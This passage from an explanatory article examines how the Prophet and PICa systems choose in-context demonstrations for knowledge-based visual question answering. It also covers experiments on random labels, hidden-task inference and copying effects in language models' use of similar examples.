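Shao and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of children around a cake and the question "What fills the balloons?" One of the nearest pool examples is a picture of inflatable kites, some apparently cat-shaped, with the question "What chemical makes cats fly?" The questions share almost no words and the scenes differ, but both answers are helium. Another neighbour, about a man blowing out a birthday candle, matches the scene but not the answer.

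### Models that write answers word by word

MCAN chooses from a list, but most newer VQA models write an answer one word at a time, so they have a vector for each word instead of a single z. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Prophet*, a longer paper from the same group, adapted the method to these models. If the query's answer has L words with vectors z¹ to zᴸ, and pool example i has Lᵢ words, the score is the average cosine similarity over every pair of words:

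πᵢ = 1 / (L × Lᵢ) × Σⱼ Σₖ cos(zʲ, zᵢᵏ)

where j runs over the query's words and k over the example's.

The average is simple, but it can score a partial match as highly as an exact one. Suppose the query's answer is "dirt bike", the same word always has the same vector, and the vectors for "dirt" and "bike" have a cosine of 0.2. A pool example with the answer "dirt bike" gives four pairs, scoring 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, which average 0.6. An example with the answer "bike" gives two pairs, scoring 0.2 and 1, which also average 0.6. In a real model the vectors also depend on the picture, the question and the preceding words, so exact ties should be rare, but longer answers will still make the ranking less precise.

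A model that generates answers word by word also has no fixed list of answers to rank. Yu and colleagues instead search for the K most probable answers with beam search, which keeps K unfinished answers at a time. At each step, it extends each one with its K most likely next words, giving K × K longer answers, and keeps the K with the highest total log-probability.

### Answer candidates

Prophet compensates for incomplete captions by adding the answer candidates recorded in step 5 to the prompt, ten by default, with their confidence scores in brackets. The small model processes the photograph itself, so its candidates can convey information about the picture that the caption omits. The scores don't add up to one because the sigmoid treats each answer separately. For a photograph of a motorcyclist in mid-air, the small model gave both "motorcross" and "motocross" a score of 0.91.

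Each demonstration also includes its own candidate answers, followed by the correct answer, to show GPT-3 how much to rely on such a list. The instruction at the top of the prompt includes a warning that the correct answer may not be in the list.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of candidates and recorded the hit rate, which is how often the correct answer was among them (allowing for partial credit):

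| Candidates in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.63 | – |
| 1 | 56.04 | 53.04 |
| 5 | 60.17 | 75.20 |
| 10 | 60.84 | 79.83 |

All four rows use answer-aware demonstrations. Including one candidate raises accuracy by 6.4 points, and going from five to ten raises it by less than one point. Removing the confidence scores from ten candidates lowers accuracy to 55.46%, lower than with a single scored candidate.

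GPT-3 kept the small model's first candidate for 68.1% of the test questions, chose a lower-ranked one for 21.8%, and gave an answer that was not among the candidates for 10.1%. On that last group, GPT-3 scored 42%, compared with 12% for the small model.

The demonstrations could lead GPT-3 to trust the small model's candidate answers too much. The small model was trained on the pool that the demonstrations come from, so its candidates for them are probably more confident, and more often right, than its candidates for a new question. In the published prompt about motorcycles, the top candidate scores between 0.91 and 0.94 in the three demonstrations but only 0.53 for the query.

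### A complete prompt

Here is a prompt in Prophet's format for the balloon question. It has two demonstrations instead of 16 and two candidates per question instead of ten, and the instruction, the captions and two of the questions are reworded.

```
Use the context and the candidate answers to answer the question.
Brackets show the confidence in each candidate. The right answer
may be missing from the list.
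```

Context: Kites shaped like animals are floating in the sky.
Question: What chemical makes cats fly?
Candidates: air (0.69), helium (0.62)
Answer: helium

Context: Someone is smiling at a birthday cake.
Question: What will he blow out?
Candidates: candle (0.99), birthday (0.02)
Answer: candle

Context: Several children are standing around a cake.
Question: What is inside the balloons?
Candidates: air (0.28), helium (0.07)
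Answer:
```

The caption doesn't mention balloons. The small model scores "air" four times as high as "helium", so taking the top candidate would give the wrong answer. GPT-3 correctly answered "helium". Its first demonstration had almost the same pair of candidates, also with "air" ahead, and the correct answer there was "helium" too.

By default, Prophet sends five such prompts for each query. It takes the 80 nearest examples, puts 16 in each prompt, and chooses the final answer by majority vote, whereas PICa used log-probability. Accuracy was 57.52% with one prompt and 60.84% with five. The GPT-3 version that Prophet used cost about 20 cents per question, or roughly $1,000 for the OK-VQA test.

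### Why matching answers should help

Shao and colleagues argue from PICa's results that similarity between answers seems to be a better guide for choosing demonstrations than similarity between questions or pictures. PICa had performed best in a cheating version that compared correct answers. A real system can't do that, but it can compare fused features instead, because the fused feature is one step away from an answer. Demonstrations chosen this way should therefore recover some of the cheating version's advantage.

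Shao and colleagues also call the demonstrations and the candidates complementary, and give cases in which the demonstrations seem to decide the answer. One question asked for the type of curtains around a canopy bed. The small model gave "curtain" a confidence of 0.11 and "lace" 0.02, but "lace" was the answer to two of the six demonstrations. GPT-3 chose "lace", which scored 0.6. Another question asked what long strap could attach to the object around a dog's neck. The top candidate was "bow", and "leash" wasn't among the five candidates, but it was the answer to a demonstration about a dog and a rope. GPT-3 correctly answered "leash".

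The same influence can also lead GPT-3 to a wrong answer. For a question about what a Mack truck was used for, the demonstrations had answers such as "haul", "construction", "tow" and "dump", and GPT-3 answered "construction". The accepted answers were "cement" and "road work", so it scored zero. "Cement" was in the list of candidates, with a score of 0.06.

"Complementary" overstates the difference between the two kinds of help, since both come from the same vector, z. The candidates are the answers with the highest scores computed from z, and the demonstrations are the examples closest to z. If the small model misreads the photograph, both will reflect the same mistake. The demonstrations do add answers that people gave to real questions, including answers the small model ranked low.

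It is also unclear from this argument how GPT-3 benefits. A demonstration with the right answer might show what kind of answer to give, or it might just put the right words in the prompt, as the paraphrased questions in KATE's pool did. The cases fit either explanation. Prophet also needs thousands of labelled examples and a trained model before it can select anything, whereas KATE could use a ready-made encoder, so the benefit has to justify the extra data and training.

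### Other language models, and the scores since 2023

In 2023 Shao and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, and accuracy dropped from 61.1% to 53.6%. They thought that only models with more than about 100 billion weights could make good use of the candidates. Yu and colleagues' later tests on OK-VQA, all with MCAN as the small model, show that size was not the real obstacle:

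| Language model | Weights (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 175 | 60.8 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 | 51.8 |
| LLaMA-1 | 65 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-2 | 7 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA-2 | 70 | 59.6 |
| Mistral | 7 | 59.7 |

Mistral, with 7 billion weights, came within about a point of GPT-3. The smallest LLaMA-1 did worse than MCAN alone, which scored 53.0%, so a weak language model can reduce accuracy even when it is given good candidates. That comparison is a little unfair to LLaMA-1 because its input limit was too short for 16 demonstrations. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 scored one to three points below the plain versions.

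Yu and colleagues also replaced MCAN with mPLUG, a model that writes its answers word by word, and raised the OK-VQA score to 62.5%. With the same model they applied Prophet to school science questions (88.2%) and to questions about text in photographs (61.3%), adding the text that a character-recognition program had read from the picture. The version published in 2025 adds Prophet++, which uses large multimodal models (language models that can take images directly) at different stages of the pipeline.

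Prophet originally scored 61.1% on OK-VQA and 55.7% on A-OKVQA, a larger dataset of the same kind. Both scores were high for the time. On OK-VQA, Prophet beat DeepMind's 80-billion-weight multimodal model, Flamingo, which scored 57.8%, but Google's PaLI had already reached 64.5% after training that used far more compute. The scores also understate how often Prophet was right, since three annotators who examined 172 of its errors judged 22.8% to be correct answers in different words.

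Multimodal models have since overtaken this approach. According to *StaR-KVQA* (2025), they get the best results on OK-VQA even without an external source of knowledge. *Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports 66.0% for an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model that searches Wikipedia, but a language model judged its answers, so the figure isn't comparable with Prophet's. *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes PICa and Prophet as costly and hard to inspect, because a very large language model produces every answer.

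Captions let a text-only language model answer questions about photographs, so a model that takes the photograph directly doesn't need them. The selection step needs only a pool of solved examples and a small model trained to answer them, so it can also work for text questions.

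## How much of the gain comes from examples with matching answers?

Prophet's extra data and training are worthwhile only if examples that share the query's answer help more than examples that merely resemble the query. Both research groups ran ablations on OK-VQA, changing one part of the system and keeping the rest the same, which give a first estimate of the difference.

### Choosing with the true answer in hand

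Yang and colleagues compared six ways of picking 16 demonstrations for GPT-3, with one prompt per question and a caption and tags in place of each photograph:

| Basis for choosing the demonstrations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Least similar questions | 40.1 |
| Random | 43.3 |
| Similar images | 44.1 |
| Similar questions | 45.8 |
| Similar images and questions | 46.5 |
| Similar questions and true answers | 49.1 |

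Examples with the least similar questions gave a score 3.2 points lower than random examples. When Yang and colleagues replaced CLIP with RoBERTa in the text-only rows, no score changed by more than 0.8 points. Similar questions helped more than similar images. Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) found the same in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* with IDEFICS, an open model with 9 billion weights that takes the photographs directly. With 16 examples, it scored 42.6% on OK-VQA when they were chosen at random, 44.0% when they were chosen by image similarity, 46.7% by question similarity and 46.9% by both.

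The last row shows a version of PICa that needs the query's correct answer to find the demonstrations, so no deployed system can use it. Yang and colleagues report its score as an upper bound, to show how much room there is for better selection. It scores 2.6 points above the best method that works without the answer.

The bound is loose. It applies to one prompt of 16 examples and one similarity measure, and a different selector could in principle exceed it. Part of the lead may also come simply from having the correct answer in the prompt.

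*How to Configure Good In-Context Sequence for Visual Question Answering* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison with Open-Flamingo, an open imitation of Flamingo. Averaged over prompts with four and eight demonstrations, the model's first version scored 36.1% on OK-VQA with random examples, 40.3% with examples chosen for similar questions, and 52.5% when the search text also included the true answer. Adding the true answer therefore raised Open-Flamingo's score by 12.2 points, compared with 3.3 points for GPT-3.

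Li and colleagues also tried a version that a real system could use, in which the model answers once and a second search uses both the question and that guess. With four demonstrations, this raised the score of Open-Flamingo's second version from 34.8% to 38.9%, but with 16 the score rose only from 39.6% to 40.1%. The first guess was wrong about two times in three, so the search often looked for examples with the wrong answer. Prophet's small model is right about half the time, so its guesses should work better.

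### Hit rate against accuracy

Yu and colleagues tested Prophet's demonstrations against four alternatives. For each, they recorded accuracy and hit rate, defined here as how often the query's correct answer appears among the answers of the selected demonstrations.

| Basis for choosing the demonstrations | Hit rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.31 | 58.66 |
| Question and image similarity (PICa's method) | 59.58 | 59.82 |
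| The small model's answer scores | 79.25 | 60.40 |
| Fused features combined with question and image | 82.45 | 60.38 |
| Fused features alone (Prophet's default) | 83.63 | 60.84 |

Switching from random examples to Prophet's default raises the hit rate by 78.3 points and accuracy by 2.2 points, or about one more correct answer for every 36 questions that gained a matching example.

PICa's method, which doesn't use answers to choose examples, already finds a matching answer for about 60% of the questions, accounting for 54 of the 78 points of hit rate. Training a model to find more matches adds the other 24 points and raises accuracy by 1.0 point.

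If two selection methods get different marks on 10% to 15% of OK-VQA's 5,046 test questions, the standard error of the difference is about half a point. The 2.2-point gain over random examples would be very unlikely to be chance, and the 1.0-point gain over PICa's method would be about two standard errors. The fused features' 0.4-point lead over the answer scores could easily be noise, so it only weakly supports the idea that the scores discard useful detail.

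Hit rate is also a coarse measure, because one matching demonstration counts as a hit even if all the others have different answers. Prophet takes a majority vote over five prompts, so a match that appears in only one of them can be outvoted four to one. The correct answer is often present among the neighbours but seldom wins a vote among them. When Bertini Baldassini and colleagues answered OK-VQA questions by a weighted vote over the answers of the 16 nearest neighbours, they were right only 15.1% of the time.

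### What the answer candidates hide

Prophet's prompts also contain the small model's answer candidates, and these seem to matter far more than the choice of demonstrations. The comparison needs some care, though. These four results all use the default five prompts:

| Answer candidates | Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16, answer-aware | 49.63 |
| Ten | None | 49.97 |
| Ten | 16, random | 58.66 |
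| Ten | 16, answer-aware | 60.84 |

Adding ten candidates to a prompt that already has good demonstrations raises accuracy by 11.2 points, about five times the 2.2 points gained by using good demonstrations instead of random ones. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the first is measured against a prompt with no candidates and the second against a prompt with random demonstrations. Adding 16 answer-aware demonstrations to a prompt that already has ten candidates raises accuracy by 10.9 points, nearly as much as adding the candidates. Random demonstrations supply 8.7 of those points, and choosing demonstrations by their answers supplies the other 2.2.

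The small model's top candidate scores 53.04%, which is better than GPT-3 did when given the candidates but no demonstrations. With one demonstration, GPT-3 overtook the small model, scoring 54.89% with a single prompt and 56.75% with five prompts of one demonstration each. One example can't cover much of OK-VQA's variety of answers, so it probably helps by showing how long an answer should be and how far to trust the candidates.

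Yu and colleagues also compared the small model's answers with Prophet's final answers, question by question. With the full prompt, both were right on 54.4% of the questions and both wrong on 29.4%. GPT-3 corrected the small model's answer on 12.0% and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 4.2%, for a net gain of 7.8 points. It therefore corrected 29% of the small model's errors and made 7% of its correct answers wrong. Without demonstrations, there was a net loss of 3.1 points. These figures show that GPT-3 needs demonstrations to use the candidates well, but not that the demonstrations need matching answers.

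The selection test may also have understated the value of matching answers, because every row included a list of ten candidates. For about four questions in five, the correct answer was already on the list, so a matching demonstration could only repeat it. GPT-3's answers from outside the list contributed only about 4.2 points in all, and some of those must have come from GPT-3's own knowledge. That leaves little room for a matching demonstration to supply an answer that the prompt lacked.

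Weakening the small model doesn't separate the effect of the candidates from that of the neighbours either, because it makes both worse. When Yu and colleagues gave the small model older picture features, its score fell by 6.2 points and Prophet's by 5.5.

### The same choice without candidates

Yu and colleagues didn't repeat the selection test without answer candidates. The closest substitute is *A Simple Baseline for Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering* (Xenos, Stafylakis and colleagues, 2023), which tests a system that has no answer candidates. The system uses the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, with 14 demonstrations per prompt and a vote over five prompts. With one caption per photograph, it scored 53.19% with random demonstrations, 56.50% with PICa's selection method and 57.56% with Prophet's.

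| Study | Candidates in the prompt | Gain from random to similar question and image (points) | Further gain from Prophet's selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-3 | None | 3.2 | – |
| Xenos and colleagues, LLaMA | None | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-3 | Ten | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The candidates seem mainly to mask the benefit of ordinary similarity, which is about three points without them and one point with them. Moving from ordinary similarity to answer-aware selection adds about one point either way. This comparison is rough because the three systems use different language models and captions.

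Xenos and colleagues also tested Prophet's selection method in their full system, which uses nine captions per photograph. It beat PICa's method on OK-VQA by 1.3 points with LLaMA and 2.1 with LLaMA 2. On A-OKVQA the gain ranged from 1.2 to 3.0 points, depending on the model and the part of the dataset. All seven comparisons favour answer-aware selection, so the benefit is probably real, but small. As they point out, it also depends on extra training data. The small model was trained on VQAv2, a general dataset with more than 440,000 training questions, before it was trained on OK-VQA.

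A better description of the photograph helped much more. Xenos and colleagues used software that finds the parts of a picture most relevant to the question and writes captions of those parts. Using these instead of generic captions raised accuracy from 43.35% to 57.56%. With nine such captions, Prophet's selection method and LLaMA 2, the system reached 61.2%, about the same as Prophet's 61.1% with GPT-3. The system used no answer candidates, which suggests that much of their value in Prophet came from making up for captions that ignored the question.

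### What the correlation can prove

Yu and colleagues observe that accuracy is "positively correlated" with the hit rate, and conclude that this verifies their hypothesis that answer-aware examples contribute significantly. Accuracy and hit rate do rise nearly together across the five rows, so a method with a higher hit rate tends to do slightly better on this task. That is useful for choosing which method to try, but it can't establish that the matching answers cause the improvement.

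A method that finds more examples with matching answers also tends to find more relevant questions and pictures. Prophet's fused features, for instance, encode the question, picture and answer together. The gain could therefore come from that relevance, with the higher hit rate only a by-product.

Matching answers could also help by showing GPT-3 the annotators' wording. OK-VQA gives no credit for a correct answer in different words, so a demonstration of the expected form can raise the score without improving the model's understanding. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, found signs of this with two open multimodal models. On OK-VQA questions, retrieved examples beat random ones when the pool was OK-VQA's own training set, but random examples did better when the pool came from TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the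 models were learning little more than the answer format. That may be right, but a pool from another dataset also has less relevant examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format.

Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the answers by replacing one part of each demonstration at a time. When they took examples chosen using the true answer and replaced only the questions with random ones, accuracy fell from 52.5% to 40.3% with the first version of Open-Flamingo and from 47.9% to 33.0% with the second. Random demonstrations scored 36.1% and 36.7%, so matching answers alone raised accuracy by about four points with the first version and lowered it by about four with the second. Similar questions with random answers scored 29.5% with the first version, which was also below random demonstrations. The large gain appeared only when the demonstrations had both similar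 questions and matching answers.

Bertini Baldassini and colleagues removed the information in the mix of labels by choosing equal numbers of nearest neighbours from each class. They used two yes-or-no tasks, one on hateful memes and one on film-review sentences shown as images. They report a gain over random examples of 18.9 points for ordinary neighbours and 8.4 for balanced ones, though averaging the scores they list gives 16.9 and 10.0. Either way, roughly half of the gain remained without a majority label to follow. The control is incomplete, however, because they put the most similar example last, so the label closest to the query was still that of the nearest neighbour.

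Not every task depends on the answers in this way. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) reports that its chosen demonstrations give the same final performance whether their labels are correct, predicted by the model or randomly shuffled.

### The missing test

None of these experiments compares neighbours that have the query's answer with equally similar neighbours that don't. That comparison would show how much a matching answer adds, and it could be done on OK-VQA as follows.

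1. For each test question, find pairs of pool examples that are equally similar to it, one with the query's answer and one with a different answer. The experimenter knows the true answers, which is acceptable in an experiment though not in a deployed system.
2. Measure similarity with an encoder that has never been trained on the answers, such as CLIP. Prophet's fused features won't do, because they already favour examples with the same answer.
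3. Build two prompts that differ only in these pairs. One gets the matching example from each pair and the other gets its partner, in the same position.
4. Repeat this with pairs that are far from the query, to see whether a matching answer helps when the question is unrelated.
5. Run all four prompts with and without answer candidates, to measure how much the candidates mask.

If matching and non-matching neighbours score the same, the gain comes from relevance, and a ready-made encoder is nearly as good as a trained one. If matching neighbours score clearly higher, hit rate is the right thing to optimise, though the model may have either learned something from the matching example or copied its answer. The experiment would also have to exclude test questions that have a paraphrase in the pool, since a matching neighbour could then be the same question with its answer.

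OK-VQA may be too small to measure this. PICa's method finds a matching answer for about 60% of the test questions, so at most roughly 3,000 are usable. If the two prompts scored differently on a tenth of those, the standard error would be nearly 0.6 points, and a one-point effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. Adding A-OKVQA questions would help.

### Separating the shortlist from the examples

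This separation is easier in text classification, because the possible answers are a fixed list of classes. The prompt in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (2023) combines randomly sampled examples with a small model's predictions and confidence scores, much like the random row in Yu and colleagues' test. *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners* (2023) reports that the large model's accuracy rises with the small model's confidence, which is consistent with Prophet losing accuracy when Yu and colleagues removed the confidence scores.

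Relying on retrieval to choose both the examples and the labels they show can work badly. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) used retrieved examples to classify Reddit comments by emotion in the GoEmotions dataset. For the 1,605 test comments whose correct label was "neutral", that label was among the three most common in the retrieved examples only 9% of the time. To answer correctly, the language model usually had to pick a label that rarely appeared in its prompt.

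Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson (2025), in *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning*, use a lightweight classifier, a logistic regression on word frequencies, to choose which classes appear in the prompt. Conformal prediction, a statistical procedure, uses held-out labelled examples to turn the classifier's probabilities into a shortlist that contains the correct class with a chosen probability, here 95%. The prompt shows two examples of each shortlisted class, with the most probable class first, and the language model picks the answer. If the shortlist has only one class, the system returns it without calling the language model.

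They compared this with prompts that show two examples of every class, chosen at random or by similarity. These are the results for a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights, as macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class, here out of 100), averaged over training sets of different sizes:

| Method | AG News (4 classes) | DBpedia (14) | Yahoo Answers (10) | GoEmotions (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
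| Classifier alone | 80.8 | 90.1 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Two random examples per class | 82.2 | 98.6 | 62.7 | 28.6 |
| Two nearest examples per class, by embedding | 86.4 | 98.8 | 61.1 | 26.5 |
| Shortlist, two examples per class | 86.9 | 96.0 | 62.6 | 32.6 |

The two middle rows are close to the missing test. Every prompt contains the correct class, so the hit rate is 100% for both methods, and every class has the same number of examples. Only the similarity of the examples changes. With the larger model, similarity helped by 4.2 points on AG News, made almost no difference on DBpedia and hurt a little on the other two datasets, for an average gain of 0.2 points. The smaller, 8-billion-weight model gained 2.9 points on average.

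The shortlist helped most on GoEmotions, where a few emotions account for most of the comments, and it beat the nearest examples there by 6.1 points. It also cut the number of demonstrations by about a third on average across the four datasets. On Yahoo Answers it only matched random examples, and on DBpedia it scored 2.8 points below the nearest ones. The 95% setting probably explains the DBpedia result. The language model already scored above 98 when the prompt covered every class, so a shortlist that omits the correct class up to one time in twenty could remove more correct answers than it added.

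## What does a model do with an example that resembles the question?

A similar example in the prompt usually raises accuracy, but accuracy doesn't show how the model used the example. Suppose the query is the product review "The strap broke on the second day", and the nearest example in the pool is "The strap came loose within a week", labelled "negative". If the model answers "negative", it may have judged the new review or repeated the old one's label. The difference matters when the nearest example's answer is wrong for the query, or when the right answer requires information from several examples.

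### Four accounts

Min and colleagues suggest that demonstrations show the model the layout of the text, the kind of input to expect and the permitted answers, and that the model then answers from what it learned in training. On this account, the strap example helps because it is a product review followed by "negative", and it would help almost as much if its label were wrong.

*In-Context Learning of Large Language Models Explained as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the process to kernel regression, which predicts an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on the cases most like the new one. In this account, the strap example counts heavily towards "negative" because it is so similar to the question.

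In *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) assume that the model's training covered many tasks, and they treat the demonstrations as noisy evidence of which one the prompt is about. The task is latent, or hidden, because the prompt need not name it. The strap example makes it more likely that the task is to judge whether a review is favourable.

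*In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a copying mechanism in language models. These models contain attention heads, small units that carry information forward from some earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier place in the text resembling the current one and raises the probability of whatever came next there. When the model is about to label the new review, such a head could find the older strap review and raise the probability of its label.

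One way to separate the accounts is to replace the labels in the prompt with random ones:

| Account | What the strap example contributes | Expected effect of random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Format and label set | The layout and the permitted answers | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Weighted vote | A heavy vote for "negative" | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Latent task | A clue to which task this is | Little change if the model learned the task in training |
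| Copying | A label to repeat | Accuracy falls wherever an example is close enough to copy |

The accounts are also compatible, since a model might copy from an example that is almost identical to the query and rely on its training when no example is that close.

### The weighted vote, worked through

Let s(x, xᵢ) be the similarity between the query x and example i, which has the label yᵢ. The vote gives label y the probability

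P(y | x) = (sum of wᵢ over the examples with yᵢ = y) / (sum of wᵢ over all examples), where wᵢ = exp(s(x, xᵢ) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how fast an example's influence drops as it becomes less similar to the query. The table covers three examples with similarities 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75 and labels +, − and −. It gives each weight as a multiple of the nearest example's weight, and this scaling doesn't change the result.

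| Temperature | 0.95 (+) | 0.80 (−) | 0.75 (−) | Probability of + |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 94% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 37% |

At a temperature of 0.05, the nearest example outvotes the other two, which is close to copying its label. At a temperature of 1, the three votes count almost equally and the majority wins. As the temperature rises further, the probability of + approaches 33% and the result becomes a plain majority vote, like the control that Liu and colleagues ran without GPT-3. Copying and majority voting are therefore extremes of the same weighted vote. If a model follows the nearest label in an experiment, we can't tell whether it is copying or taking a vote weighted heavily toward the nearest example.

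The formula also depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the vote. Three examples unrelated to the query can therefore produce as confident a vote as three close ones. A real model draws on its training too, so the vote can be at most part of what it does.

### What random labels do

Min and colleagues ran the random-label test on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six of these for the two largest models. They gave each model 16 randomly chosen examples and scored the labels in two ways. The direct method scores each label by its probability after the query, and the channel method scores it by the probability of the query's text after the label.

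Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even labels that were all wrong often did little damage. With them, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement that correct examples gave over a zero-shot prompt on multiple-choice tasks. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still beat the zero-shot prompt. If the answers had come from a vote among the examples, random labels would have reduced accuracy to chance.

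Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most configurations. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Leaving out the labels gave results close to or worse than those of a zero-shot prompt.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found something similar on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Scrambling the text of the questions and options in the demonstrations didn't stop the model from answering with one of the option letters, but replacing the letters and the word "Answer" did. This is good evidence about how a model learns the form of an answer, but it doesn't show how the model picks the right letter.

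Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, these models do not learn new tasks from a prompt. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disagree in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They repeated the test with newer open models of up to 70 billion weights and fitted as many examples as they could into the prompt, up to 140 for SST-2. Random labels cut the accuracy of the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 by 34.8 points on SST-2 and 24.4 points on AG News, a topic-labelling task, but by only 3.6 points on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Falcon-7B, a smaller model, lost 6.8 points on SST-2.

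Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why their results differ from those of Min and colleagues. Min and colleagues used only 16 examples, and random labels do more damage as the number of examples grows. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights, and random labels affect larger models more. Some of their tasks were so hard for the models that accuracy was already near chance, and random labels could hardly lower it. Accuracy is also less sensitive than the probability the model gives to the correct label. When Kossen and colleagues randomised only some of the SST-2 labels, the 70-billion-weight model's accuracy stayed about level until 60% of them were random, but that probability dropped as soon as 20% were.

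Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. Two of the researchers collected 109 private messages they had sent each other, and the models had to identify who wrote a new message from labelled examples. All but one of the models did better than chance. The format account can't explain this, because the models could learn how these two people write only from the prompt. Min's results and Kossen's are compatible if models rely on their training when it covers the task and on the labels when it does not.

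### Evidence for a hidden task

An invented example shows how the latent-task account can accommodate both sets of random-label results. Suppose a model allows for two tasks, ordinary sentiment judgement and the same task with the labels swapped, and training has made the ordinary one a million times more likely. Suppose also that, under either task, 90% of labels follow that task's rule. Each swapped label in the prompt then multiplies the odds on the swapped task by nine, and each correct label divides them by nine. If the prompt has seven more swapped labels than correct ones, the swapped task becomes the more likely of the two, since 9⁷ is about 4.8 million.

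In a prompt with 16 random labels, a surplus that large occurs in about 4% of draws, so accuracy barely falls. With 140 random labels, it occurs in about 28% of draws. Under these assumptions, random labels do much more harm in long prompts than in short ones, as in the two studies.

The account explains consistently swapped labels less well. In the invented example, eight swapped labels make the swapped task 43 times as likely as the ordinary one, and every further example multiplies that by nine, so the swapped task should soon be nearly certain. When Kossen and colleagues swapped all the labels, their models only partly learned the new rule. At the largest prompt size, the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 was only 2 points less accurate on swapped SST-2 labels than on ordinary ones, but it was 51 points less accurate on AG News, where each of the four topics was given the next one's name. Its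 predictions also remained less certain, and the gap seemed to level off instead of closing. Telling the models that the labels were swapped helped only when there were few examples. Neutral labels such as A and B were equally easy to learn in either direction, which suggests that the difficulty with swapped labels came from what the words "positive" and "negative" had meant in training.

Neither the latent-task account nor the weighted vote can explain effects of order, because each formula gives the same answer however the examples are arranged. Kossen and colleagues tested for such effects using prompts with equal numbers of ordinary and swapped labels, arranged with the ordinary labels first, the swapped labels first, or the two alternating. Predictions differed across the three arrangements, and models leaned towards whichever rule the later examples followed. Either formula would need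 an extra term for position to account for this. Such a term would help to explain why Su and colleagues put the nearest example last.

### When a model repeats the nearest answer

Min and colleagues drew their examples at random, so few would have resembled the query closely enough to copy. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) repeated the random-label test with nearest neighbours, using GPT-J on three sets of customer reviews and a different sentence encoder to find the neighbours. Random labels made little difference when the examples were random, but they were much worse than correct labels when the examples were nearest neighbours. Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect, in which the model's answer leans heavily towards the label of an example very similar to the query.

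One illustration has three examples, and the middle one is close to the query, a review that says a media player isn't worth its price. One outer example is labelled "great" and the other "terrible". The model answered "great" when the middle label was "great" and "terrible" when it was "terrible". These answers would fit either copying or a majority vote, because the outer labels cancel out and the middle one decides the vote.

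The next experiment was more direct. Lyu and colleagues put an exact copy of the query among the examples, sometimes with the correct label and sometimes with the wrong one, and counted how often the model gave the label of the copy:

| Label on the identical example | GPT-J (%) | GPT-NeoX (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| Wrong | 73.9 | 81.7 |

With 16 random examples, GPT-J normally got about 84% of these reviews right and 16% wrong. When one of the examples was a mislabelled copy of the review being tested, it gave the wrong label 73.9% of the time. GPT-NeoX, a larger model with 20 billion weights, did so even more often.

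Kossen and colleagues found a weaker effect. In prompts with ten SST-2 examples, repeating the query once did not reliably make the model copy its label, but repeating it four times did. The findings partly agree, since GPT-J also did not give the wrong label about a quarter of the time. The scoring method may explain some of the remaining difference. Lyu and colleagues used the channel method here, in which the model scores the query's text after each possible label. If the same sentence already follows "terrible" earlier in the prompt, the model can give it a high probability by continuing the repetition, which is what induction heads do. Kossen and colleagues measured the probability of the label itself, a single word, so copying competes with the model's own judgement of the sentence.

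Copying also makes the most sense when the example is identical to the question. A person who saw the same review twice would expect the same label, and any weighted vote with a low temperature would give it that label too. The experiment shows that one example can override the answer a model would otherwise give, but it is weaker evidence about examples that are merely similar.

In a second set of experiments in the same paper, Lyu and colleagues paired sentences from ordinary web text with random labels and switched off the attention heads most responsible for copying. Accuracy improved with every way of choosing the sentences, most of all with nearest neighbours. The improvement was much smaller when the examples used synonyms of the labels, such as "good" where the answer had to be "great". This is consistent with the model copying words, since copying a synonym would not produce the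 required answer. Copying was bound to hurt accuracy here because the labels were random, but correctly labelled neighbours can also mislead a model, as the next section discusses.

### Copying against combining

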